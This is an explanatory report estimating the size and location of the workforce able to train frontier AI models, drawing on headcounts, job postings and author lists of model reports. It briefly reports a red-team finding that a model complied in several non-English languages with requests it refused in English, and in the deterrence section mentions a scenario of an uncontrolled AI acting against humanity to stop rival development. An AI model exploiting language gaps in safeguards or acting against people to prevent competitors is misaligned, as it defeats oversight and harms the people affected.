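# Size and geographic concentration of the frontier AI research workforce

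## Who can train a frontier AI model, and why their number matters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. The companies and institutes that train these models, called frontier developers, are mostly in the United States and China. They need thousands of specialised chips, a very large body of text, and people who know how to use both to train a working model. The number of these people matters because, if few enough have that skill, losing them would stop the work.

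Accounts of the AI job market often suggest that few people can train a frontier model. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, a Fortune report on researchers changing employers, wrote that a "relatively small group" has the experience to train and improve frontier models. That may well be right, but a relatively small group could include thousands of people. High pay doesn't necessarily mean that these people are hard to replace, either. A company may pay a fortune for someone it could replace in six months, because a six-month delay could put it behind its competitors.

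### The work, stage by stage

Most frontier models are language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the network predicts text well. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes in unusual detail how a company builds one. The model was not the most capable at the time, but it was built in stages that are common to the field.

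Engineers begin with data. Microsoft AI drew 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, processed every source itself, and tried to keep out text written by other AI models. The team then had to decide how much of each kind to use, a choice where intuition can mislead. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, gives the example that adding a large archive of scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though the papers seem like excellent training text.

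Model design comes next: how many layers the network has, and how they connect. Nobody can afford to try every idea at full size, and small trials mislead, because the benefit of a new idea often shrinks as the amount of computation grows. Microsoft AI's researchers therefore trained a "ladder" of models of increasing size, starting at 12 layers (the finished model has 78), and fitted a curve to the results:

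L = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the model's error on text it has not seen, C is the computation used in training, and A, α and E are constants that the researchers estimate from the ladder. The curve for the existing design shows how much computation that design would need to match a proposed new one. Dividing that amount by the computation the new design used gives its "efficiency gain", and a value above 1 means the new design is more efficient. One alternative layout scored 0.94 when the researchers counted arithmetic operations and 0.73 when they measured running time. A designer who understood the mathematics but not the hardware would have thought it nearly as good as the existing design.

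Keeping the machines running is a job in itself. Microsoft AI ran its main training on about 8,000 chips working together, and at that scale something is always breaking, whether a chip, a network link or the process that saves the model's progress. The engineers measured "goodput", the ideal length of the run divided by its actual length, and reached 90 per cent, with 51 hours lost. Such work has long needed people on call. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model in late 2021, on roughly a thousand chips over 56 days, the engineers who kept the run going left a 114-page log, according to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model.

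This work prepares for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from the full dataset by predicting it piece by piece. Microsoft AI followed pre-training with a shorter phase on 3.55 trillion tokens, weighted towards science, mathematics and code. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving.

Post-training turns that raw model into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent. Microsoft AI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The team trained three specialist versions, one for scientific reasoning, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into a single model.

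Evaluation runs alongside all the other steps. Besides using standard tests and comparisons by human judges, Microsoft AI had people try to provoke harmful answers. These testers found that the model complied with requests in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused in English, so the team added multilingual examples to the safety training.

Training an AI model takes fewer people once others have already done the same thing. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. They would need a few more colleagues for each added domain, such as images, other languages or post-training. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article in the model-training newsletter Interconnects, gives a similar estimate for post-training. Tülu 3, a project at the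 research institute Ai2, had more than 20 authors, ran from mid-July to late November 2024 and tested about 1,000 versions of its models. The article estimates that two to four engineers could apply the same approach now that the recipe is public. Its rule of thumb is that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

A single expert can still do a lot alone. About 80 per cent of the Tülu 3 experiments used a small model and finished within a day, and one person can plausibly design, run and interpret an experiment of that size, write a data filter or build a test. But it takes a team to keep thousands of chips synchronized around the clock, gather data from many kinds of source, or test a model in dozens of languages.

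Some of this work, such as data collection and building evaluations, grows easily with more staff, according to Interconnects. The final decisions on architecture and data are different because somebody has to fit every proposed improvement into one model, and spreading that job over many people "seems impossible". The article explains this as a management problem, in which large teams breed politics and block the flow of information. This doesn't show that only a handful of people are able to make the decisions, because a company can have many people fit for a job that only a few should do at once.

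### Three groups of very different size

Public figures on "AI talent" range from a few hundred people to tens of millions, largely because they count different groups.

The widest group consists of people with AI skills. *Technical Tiers* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, starts from the OECD's definition of the AI workforce, "workers possessing the skills necessary to develop and maintain AI systems", and puts the talent pool of 31 countries at about 1.6 million. The study sampled 1,000 professional profiles from each country and used a language model to sort them into three tiers. The bottom tier covers people who are interested in AI but work in non-technical or unrelated jobs. The middle tier covers software developers and data scientists who use basic machine learning at most. The top tier covers specialists who develop or apply deep learning, the family of methods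 behind all current frontier models. South Korea had the highest share of specialists, at 27 per cent. Even if every country matched it, the pool would hold only about 430,000 of them. The sorting was also rough, agreeing with human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles. The top tier includes, for example, people who train networks to spot faults in photographs of circuit boards, and most of its specialists have never worked on a frontier model.

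Research and engineering staff at frontier developers are a far smaller group, in the tens of thousands. They design, build, train or test models, and the group does not include sales, management or support staff. The data company Zeki, whose figures Nolan reported, counted 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies in August 2026.

Contributors to one model are the people its developer credits in a technical report or announcement, and they usually number in the hundreds. This figure misleads most easily because it leaves out colleagues who worked on other models, and so understates how many people at a company have the skill. It is also a poor guide to how many people would be needed to repeat the work. Llama 3 has 559 listed authors, but two or three people could supposedly pre-train it today, although the 559 did much more than pre-training.

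The field can look tiny or enormous depending on which group is counted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, based on adding up the contributor lists of six models and allowing for companies that publish none. Zeki's count, made the following year from public information about individual employees, is four times as high. Some of the gap must come from hiring in between and from a different choice of companies, but contributor lists also don't include all staff. The 2025 paper also puts attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions.

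### Know-how that nobody has written down

The number of people who can already do this work matters partly because newcomers cannot learn all of it from documents. Some of it depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by practice and personal contact and have not fully written down. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell" (Simić, Olarte Martinez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Semantic Web and Creative AI*).

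Hugging Face planned to train its small model SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens, but stopped after one trillion and started again. In its guide to training models, it complains that published papers present clean experiments and choices that look obvious in hindsight. They leave out the sudden jumps in error, the data-loading faults, and the subtle bugs in how the software splits a model across chips, which spoil a run without halting it. After a few such runs, an engineer learns which odd-looking curves are harmless and which indicate a problem. Hugging Face therefore calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

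Some of the knowledge a technology depends on may not be in any manual, so that newcomers can learn it only by working beside experienced people. If those people are gone before anyone has learned from them, the technology can be lost. Their successors would still have the manuals and machines, but they would have to rediscover the rest by trial and error, which can take years, and they may give up. Sociologists have made this argument about the design of nuclear weapons.

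The argument requires that few people have the tacit knowledge and that relearning it is slow. The existence of tacit knowledge is not enough, since every skilled trade has it. Such scarce, slow-to-relearn knowledge is called critical expertise, meaning skill that a programme cannot replace quickly and without which it would stop or slow sharply. If an engineer's absence halts a training run tonight but a colleague can restart it tomorrow, the engineer's skill is valuable but not critical.

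The know-how for training AI may not be so concentrated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes it as spread across code, documents, conversations and the minds of many employees, unlike a model's weights, which a company can keep in one place. The report is concerned with theft, but knowledge held in so many places is also hard to lose. Some of it is built into published models, so other developers can reuse solutions to problems they never faced. According to Hugging Face, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 started from that of DeepSeek-V3.

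People take their unwritten know-how with them when they change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) draws on earlier research into "learning by hiring", in which firms acquire technical know-how by recruiting engineers from companies that already have it. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect particular facts, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that they do not stop people from taking general expertise to a new employer. The unwritten share of know-how may be shrinking. The experiments in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used language models to infer know-how from experts' decisions and put it into words for novices. If this also works for training AI models, a departing engineer would take less away.

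Departures can still do harm, though interrupting a project is far less serious than losing a technology. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust and on teams that stay together for long periods, and that frequent exits can interrupt projects and unsettle those who remain.

### Who has raised the question for AI

Writers on deterrence between states have come to this subject through the idea that a great power might sabotage a rival's AI programme. Such a power would fear that the rival alone would have superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every kind of thinking. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the arguments for and against this prediction. It lists attacks on AI researchers among the actions a state might take, but most of its discussion concerns computing hardware, and it does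 not separately estimate how much losing researchers would slow a programme.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would restrict AI research as well as computing power. They argue that a cap on computing power would not hold by itself, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability roughly threefold each year. They think inspectors could check compliance with the research restrictions partly because so few people, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands", have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues cite as one precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists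 in peaceful employment. Their plan depends on researchers being few enough to find, whether or not others could replace them, and they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware, working on a quite different approach to AI, might escape notice.

Scher and colleagues mention in passing that an AI system humans no longer control might act against humanity to stop people from building a powerful competitor. In that case, the staff of today's frontier developers would be the wrong group to count, because anyone who could learn the work in time would also be a potential threat to the system.

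## How many people the leading AI companies employ to build models

Zeki's figure of 20,900 is the most direct public estimate, because Zeki looked for individual employees at ten companies rather than for AI skills in the whole workforce. Nolan explains that the count covers research and applied scientists, engineers who support research or build machine-learning systems, and "members of technical staff", a title that OpenAI and Anthropic give to many kinds of engineer. It leaves out managers, executives, interns and anyone in a non-technical or customer-facing job.

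Some of these choices make the number too low. The count excludes people who manage pre-training teams, even though a manager may know more about training than anyone on the team. It may also exclude an engineer who keeps thousands of chips running if their job title is just "software engineer". And Zeki relies on public information, so it will miss people who don't say online where they work.

Other choices make the count too high as a measure of how many people work on frontier models. It includes research scientists whatever their subject, and some at Google DeepMind work on robotics, computer vision and the structure of proteins. Zeki's own data suggest that this inflates the count considerably. Only 15.6 per cent of the people who joined DeepMind's research and engineering staff over 12 months specialised in large language models or multimodal systems, which also handle images or sound.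 The share was 19.2 per cent among those who left.

If those proportions held across all ten companies, about 3,300 to 4,000 of the 20,900 people would be specialists in language models. The number who help to build frontier models is probably higher than 4,000, because OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer scientific side projects than DeepMind, and because engineers who maintain the training software contribute without necessarily being language model specialists. But it would be wrong to assume that all 20,900 do this work.

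It is also unclear how many Chinese companies the count covers, because Nolan does not list the ten companies. Zeki has figures for DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports gains at Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. If all six are among the ten, at most four of the others can be Chinese. *Leading AI companies*, an index of the research institute Epoch AI's work on the industry, refers to six leading AI firms in China, so at least two of those would be missing from the count.

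### Companies full of newcomers

Zeki estimates that since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 97 per cent a year at OpenAI, 152 per cent at Anthropic and 27 per cent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic started from a much smaller base than DeepMind, which makes fast percentage growth easier. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts the total number of employees in late 2023 at 770 for OpenAI and 300 for Anthropic.

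If growth over the past year was typical, about 60 per cent of Anthropic's research and engineering staff joined during that year, as did half of OpenAI's and a fifth of DeepMind's. These shares are minimums because they leave out anyone hired to replace staff who left.

Both companies kept releasing better models while half their researchers and engineers were new. Newcomers may learn the work within months, or a smaller group of long-serving staff may have done the difficult parts while the newcomers did the rest. Headcounts are consistent with both explanations, which are harder to tell apart because many of the newcomers had already worked at other frontier developers. Hiring from another developer raises a company's headcount without increasing the number of people in the world who can do the work. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the whole sector has risen by 23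 per cent a year since 2022, much slower than the growth at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Total staff

Companies publish their total headcount more often than how many employees build models. The most reliable recent total is Anthropic's, because it comes from its filing to sell shares to the public. The filing lists about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

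OpenAI's total is less certain. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, cited a March Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that the company had about 4,500 employees and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. Meeting that target would have required a net gain of about 375 employees a month. The report said that most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, but did not give the split.

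Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had thousands of full-time staff in 2025 but were "still well behind" Google DeepMind. The gap must have narrowed since then if the growth rates Zeki reports are even roughly right.

These totals are hard to compare. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of revenue, staff and computing costs, uses DeepMind's staff to represent Google, because most people at Google do not work on AI. But OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople whose counterparts at Google work outside DeepMind, and some of Google's AI staff may work outside DeepMind too. Epoch AI also tries to count only full-time, permanent employees, leaving out groups such as part-time data contractors, who write and grade training examples. A company that hires its own employees for this work will therefore look bigger than one that outsources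 it.

Another problem is that staff figures may be months old when they are reported, as Epoch AI warns. To estimate current staff, it assumes that a company has kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. This assumption is reasonable for a steady business but risky for one that doubles its staff in a year, where a six-month-old figure could be too low by nearly a third.

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had between 10,000 and 12,000 employees, depending on how closely OpenAI kept to its plan. If half of them were research and engineering staff, then around 70 per cent of the 20,900 people in Zeki's count worked at the other eight companies. The skills needed to build large models are therefore spread more widely than the fame of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests, even if not all of the other eight are at the frontier.

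### What the companies are hiring for

Job advertisements give a clue to how many of those employees build models. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the positions open at several developers in early March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and research was a small one.

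In the year to early 2026, the share of open jobs in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Part of this growth came from jobs for technical people who help customers use AI, which rose from 5 to 11 per cent of the total at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 per cent at OpenAI. These people may write code, but they don't train models. Research made up 12 per cent of open jobs at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, so OpenAI was advertising more than twice as many of these technical customer jobs as research jobs.

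The number of research openings was also small in absolute terms. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3 per cent of its openings. That implies a total of about 700, roughly 50 of them in research.

Job advertisements do not show that only 7 per cent of OpenAI's employees are researchers, or that the company hired only 50 more. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none, and a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Companies also recruit some researchers by approaching them directly, and may never advertise those jobs.

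"Research" is also a narrower category than "research and engineering". Anthropic was advertising for a team that builds reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during post-training. OpenAI had openings in robotics and 15 openings for work on a consumer device. All of these jobs are technical, but only the work on environments contributes directly to training a language model. A count of engineers would include all three groups, while a strict count of researchers might leave out some of the people who build the environments.

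Google's existing sales force sells DeepMind's Gemini models, so DeepMind's job advertisements show little about sales staffing. xAI had 27 openings for people who produce or label training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind advertised none and mostly buy such work from outside or recruit for it less visibly. Filling those jobs would raise xAI's headcount without adding anyone who can design a training run.

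Past headcounts also suggest that the share of staff who build models is falling. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha, and its total staff have roughly tripled every year since, while its research and engineering staff have grown about two and a half times a year, according to Zeki. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to about 4,500 three years later, or about 125 per cent a year, compared with Zeki's figure of 97 per cent for research and engineering. The periods don't match exactly, and Zeki may be slow to pick up new employees, but the pattern is the same at both companies and agrees with the advertisements.

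### Why other counts run to hundreds of thousands

Counts of the wider AI workforce are much larger because they include people who have never worked for a frontier developer. The most careful recent count is *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It argues that earlier counts mixed up people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose work AI may change. Those counts could include both an engineer who trains models and a marketing manager who lists "ChatGPT" as a skill.

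CSET estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States, less than 1 per cent of the country's workforce, held jobs in March 2026 that require specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI. Its researchers trained a program to recognise advertisements for these roles, ran it on US job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, then used a set of employee profiles to estimate how many people hold such jobs. Employers advertised 331,445 of these jobs in 2025.

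That is still 25 times Zeki's count, although Zeki includes people outside the United States. Most of the difference comes from CSET's definition, which includes anyone who designs, trains, fine-tunes, scales or deploys AI systems. An engineer who adapts a published model to sort insurance claims would count, and far more employers hire for that kind of work than for training frontier models.

Interface addressed the same problem with its three tiers, which its later study *Talent in, Talent out* names more clearly as AI-literate professionals, software and data specialists, and AI researchers and engineers. Only the last group resembles the staff that Zeki counts.

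These two careful estimates still disagree. Interface's top tier includes at most about 430,000 people across 31 countries, while CSET counts 519,000 AI developers in the United States alone. This may be largely because CSET includes people who deploy systems, some of whom Interface would put in its middle tier. Terms like "AI researchers and engineers" have no fixed meaning, and a small change in the definition can change the total by more than the entire staff of the frontier developers.

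Counts based on skills are higher still. In *The Invisible AI Workforce*, Westover and Tang used data on more than three million professionals and concluded that people with substantial AI abilities outnumber those with AI job titles by about 20 to 1. They were writing for recruiters, who may well find good candidates that a search by job title would miss. The ratio is a better guide to how many people might learn to train a frontier model than to how many can do it now.

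Most of these counts depend on what people write about themselves online, and they can be badly wrong for a single company. Revelio Labs supplied Interface's later study with data on 616 million people. Its *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists a 14.7 per cent fall in staff during 2024 and a headcount of 464 in December 2025, with an average salary of $75,500, for OpenAI OpCo, a legal entity through which OpenAI does business. Three months later, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, according to the Financial Times. Revelio's software probably matched only the profiles that use the legal name, plus some unrelated ones. Such an error has little effect on a national total, because the same people are still counted under another employer.

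China is a more serious gap in the data. Interface describes the market for AI talent as a "US-India duopoly in volume", which leaves out China even though it has several frontier developers. This is probably because people in China seldom post profiles on the sites from which Revelio collects its data, rather than because the country has so few AI workers. Epoch AI has had a similar problem with companies, and has left Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, out of its database for lack of data.

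The table sets the main counts side by side, along with the estimate from contributor lists given earlier.

| Number | What it counts | Date | Source | What it misses or mixes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,900 | Research and engineering staff at ten companies | August 2026 | Zeki, in Nolan | Misses managers and people with no public profile; includes work on other kinds of AI; coverage of China unclear |
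| About 5,300 | All Anthropic employees | September 2026 | EconoTimes | Mixes researchers with sales and support staff; one US company |
| About 4,500 | All OpenAI employees | March 2026 | Tetley | Mixes researchers with sales and support staff; unnamed sources; out of date if hiring went to plan |
| About 5,000 | Technical staff at the top AI companies, from contributor lists | 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Misses staff whom no list credits |
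| About 519,000 | People who develop or deploy AI systems in the United States | March 2026 | CSET | Mostly people outside frontier developers; leaves out China and every other country |
| About 1.6 million | People with AI skills in 31 countries, in three tiers | April 2025 | Interface | Includes non-technical workers; online profiles probably miss most people in China |

### Could it be only a few hundred people?

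Recruiters and executives often put the number of people who can do this work at a few hundred or a few thousand. Such claims are hard to check because they rarely come with a definition, let alone a count. Nolan refers to a "relatively small group" without giving its size, though the same article reports Zeki's figure of 20,900. Scher and colleagues base their range, "thousands or tens of thousands", on a count, and Zeki's later figure falls within it.

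If only 300 people could do the work, they would make up about one in 70 of the research and engineering staff at Zeki's ten companies. That is believable if "the work" means having led the pre-training of a frontier model from start to finish, because there are few such projects and each needs few leaders. But that count would leave out deputies who could take over, and nobody has tested how many of them there are.

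An estimate of a few thousand fits the evidence better. That would be about one in seven of Zeki's 20,900, close to the share of DeepMind's recent recruits who specialise in language models. It also seems a reasonable estimate of how many people have personally done an essential part of training a frontier model, such as choosing the data, designing the network or running the reinforcement learning. Including engineers who could do such a job after a few months working with experienced colleagues probably brings the total above ten thousand. The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that this wider group is large, since both companies have had to make thousands of new employees productive.

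Some of the low estimates may once have been right. In February 2023 OpenAI had 375 employees, including non-research staff, and a month later it released GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public. Anthropic started that year with 85 people and released its first Claude model in March. An estimate at the time that a few hundred people at the two companies knew how to build a frontier model would probably have been close. The two companies now employ more than 20 times as many people, so even an accurate estimate from 2023 is of little use today.

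Staff counts also leave out people who trained frontier models and have since left. Former DeepMind researchers have founded several companies, and others leave the large developers for universities or smaller firms. They still know how to train these models, although their knowledge will soon be outdated. More people are therefore able to train a frontier model than are doing so at any one time.

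The amount of work each person can do is also changing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Spending on agents does not measure useful research, and monthly doubling cannot last long. But if agents take over much of the programming and testing, losing some engineers could slow a developer less than the drop in headcount would suggest. The developer might also depend more on the people who decide what the agents should work on, and they can't be identified from a count of job titles.

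## How many people sign the technical reports of leading models

The list of contributors in a model's technical report is the best public evidence of how many people worked on that model. A company's headcount gives only the total number of people it employs to build models. When a company has published several lists, comparing them also shows how many people stayed from one model to the next.

### DeepSeek's first five papers

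The most detailed study of such lists concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese frontier developer founded in 2023. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, examines the five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and January 2025. Four describe general models (DeepSeek LLM, V2, V3 and the reasoning model R1), and the other describes DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model for writing code.

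The study counts 223 authors. Of these, 31 signed all five papers, 50 signed four, 64 signed three, 55 signed two and 22 signed one. These figures add up to 222, so there is an error of one somewhere. Zegart and Johnston call the 31 the "Key Team", which could suggest a small permanent core surrounded by people who come and go.

But the figure of 31 depends partly on which papers DeepSeek chose to publish. The coding paper has only 39 authors, so no more than 39 people could have signed all five papers, however many had worked on every general model. Anyone who missed only the coding paper is in the group of 50 who signed four of the five. Since 31 of the coding paper's 39 authors signed all five, at most eight of the 50 signed it, so at least 42 signed all four general papers. With the 31, that makes at least 73 people who worked on every general model, more than twice the size of the Key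 Team. The first of those models had only 86 authors, so nearly all of them were still being credited a year later.

Most people outside this core were not short-term staff either. Zegart and Johnston combined the two published versions of R1's author list and found 201 names. Only about 20 people who had signed an earlier paper were missing. Most of those who signed just two or three papers had started appearing later rather than dropped out.

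The number of authors grew from 86 on DeepSeek's first paper to 156 on V2, four months later, partly through new hiring and partly because DeepSeek changed who got credit. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a shorter brief by the same researchers, reports that the first paper mentioned another 53 contributors without making them authors. They worked in business, compliance, design and data annotation, which means labelling examples for a model to learn from. DeepSeek later made 40 of them authors of at least one paper.

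The lists for V2 and V3 are more informative because they sort people by job. V3 has 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two in more than one of these groups. About 150 research and engineering staff contributed to a model that DeepSeek reported was better than other open models and comparable to the leading closed ones.

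### From 200 names to almost 600

DeepSeek's later author lists are much longer. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution (2026) published an update by Johnston and Zegart that added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had grown to 356, even though the update used a stricter rule for whom to include. It again found 31 people who had signed every paper, of which there were now seven. The group cannot be exactly the same, because one of the original 31 is not on V4's list, and the stricter rule may also have changed who was counted.

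V4 came out in April 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits 318 people, 270 in research and engineering and 48 in business and compliance. Five months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits 591, with 465 in research and engineering and 126 in business and compliance. The number of research and engineering names more than tripled from V3 to V4.1-Flash, in under two years.

V4.1-Flash credits nearly twice as many people as V4, more likely because DeepSeek credits most of its employees and had many more of them by September than because the new model needed that many more people. DeepSeek did redesign parts of the network and teach it to handle images, but it describes the post-training as standard practice carried over from V4, with "no algorithmic innovation". A new model also does not obviously require 78 more people in business and compliance. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a newsletter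 article on the model's release, relays a Chinese press report that the company had been recruiting students at Peking University for a new marketing unit.

If so, the V4.1-Flash list is closer to a staff directory than to a record of who was needed for the model. That makes it more useful as a headcount, and headcounts of Chinese developers are scarce. Nine of the 465 names have an asterisk, which DeepSeek uses to mark people who have left, so the company probably had about 450 research and engineering staff in the autumn of 2026. That is a small number for a company whose models come within months of the best, but it is about three times as many people as DeepSeek credited for V3.

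### Lists for other models

Google has published by far the longest author list. Its report on the Gemini 2.5 models has 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. The initials of the first 43 names spell out a joke, so a place near the top of the list does not indicate how much someone contributed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an effort by more than 3,000 people across Google, including operations staff.

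Google's list has almost as many names as there are language model specialists at all ten companies in Zeki's count, by the lower estimate of 3,300. Even if that estimate is too low, Google must have credited many people who are not language model specialists.

OpenAI credited far fewer people for o1, its reasoning model of late 2024. Zegart and Johnston found 265 authors on o1's system card, which describes the model's abilities and how OpenAI tested its safety. That is close to the 201 for R1, which DeepSeek released weeks later and reported as performing about as well as o1. The two lists may not cover the same kinds of work, though. A system card is a natural place to credit safety testers, while R1's authors include people who labelled data.

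The bibliography of *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) names at least 84 authors for GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model from 2025. The total is probably well over 100, because the list is largely alphabetical and those 84 names only reach J.

The reports for two South Korean models list far fewer people. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), on a model from the company Upstage, names 39 core contributors and 13 others. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 43 people, of whom 18 worked on the model, 20 on data, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance.

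The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi has documented its work more openly than any of these companies. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and the university has published the training data, code, logs of 58 training runs and 380 intermediate versions of the models. It is still hard to say how many people took part, because the report groups contributors by the part of the project they worked on, and adding up the groups would count many people more than once.

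| Model | Released | People credited | Standing at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 265 | Among the best at reasoning | Zegart and Johnston |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 | Best open model, close to the leading closed ones | Zegart and Johnston |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 201 | Comparable to o1 | Zegart and Johnston |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | 3,295 | Among the most capable models | Slashdot |
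| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | At least 84 | Strong Chinese open model | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | 318 | Ahead of other Chinese open models, three to six months behind the frontier | *DeepSeek-V4*; ChinaTalk |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | 52 | Unclear | Park and colleagues |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 43 | Unclear | Baek and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 591 | Level with leading closed models on most tests, weaker on expert science | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
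| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | No clear total | First or second of five open models on most coding and agent tests | *K2-Horizon* |

Most of the standings come from the developers' own tests, and they may choose tests that suit their models. ChinaTalk, for example, thought DeepSeek's V4 was further behind the frontier than the three to six months the company admitted to.

### The smallest team that trained a strong model

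A.X K2 has the shortest complete list in the table, with 43 names. A team of that size can certainly train a large language model, but A.X K2 is weak evidence that it can train one near the frontier, because there is no good comparison with the leading models.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has an even shorter list, with 39 authors, and DeepSeek reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best closed models, on coding tasks. Those 39 people started with a partly trained copy of V2, a model with four times as many authors (156), and trained it on another six trillion tokens with an emphasis on code.

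DeepSeek's V3 is the best candidate among general models, with about 150 research and engineering staff. DeepSeek pre-trained it from scratch, and its standing is well established because R1, which drew worldwide attention a month later, was built on it. GLM-4.5 may have had a team of similar size.

V3 shows that 150 people were enough, but a team of 80 might also have managed it, perhaps more slowly or with fewer experiments. The list also does not show how much time each person spent. Someone who worked on V3 for two weeks counts the same as someone who worked on it for a year, so the total could be 150 person-years or much less.

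### Why a list can be too long or too short

A list can be too long, most obviously because companies credit people who could not have trained the model. Google includes operations staff, and DeepSeek includes its business and compliance department, though these people may have been necessary for the release.

An author list may also cover several models. V4 comes in two sizes, K2-Horizon in six, and the Gemini 2.5 report covers a whole family. Training a family takes more people than training its largest model, but not many times more, since the models share most of their data and software. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens.

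Some of the people credited don't work for the developer. Solar Open 2 lists 52 contributors, 12 of whom belong to universities, so an estimate of Upstage's staff based on the list would be almost a third too high.

Other author lists leave out people who did essential work, most clearly data labellers. DeepSeek did not list them as authors on its first paper, credited about 30 on each of the V2 and V3 papers, and has no such category for V4. Labellers may have been listed under another category, gone uncredited, or been replaced by outside contractors and automatic methods. Outside contractors who label data for the American developers are unlikely to appear as authors either.

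Technical reports can also leave out the people who run the computers. The A.X K2 report lists only two infrastructure engineers, too few to run a data center day and night, so others must have kept the machines working. Reports can also omit staff at chip makers and cloud companies, whose help a developer may depend on during a difficult training run.

An author list also leaves out the people whose published work the developers relied on. The K2-Horizon team copied the number of layers, the width and the arrangement of attention heads (the parts that relate each word to the others) from Alibaba's Qwen3 for three of its smaller models. Its two largest models follow a design that DeepSeek had published, in which only a fraction of the network is active for each word. Hundreds of people at Alibaba and DeepSeek had in effect already tested these choices, so the size of a team that reuses them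 is weak evidence of how many people it would take to advance the frontier.

After a loss of staff, a new team could restart the work from the same published designs. Since K2-Horizon, it would also have a complete set of data, code and training logs for models not far behind the best open ones.

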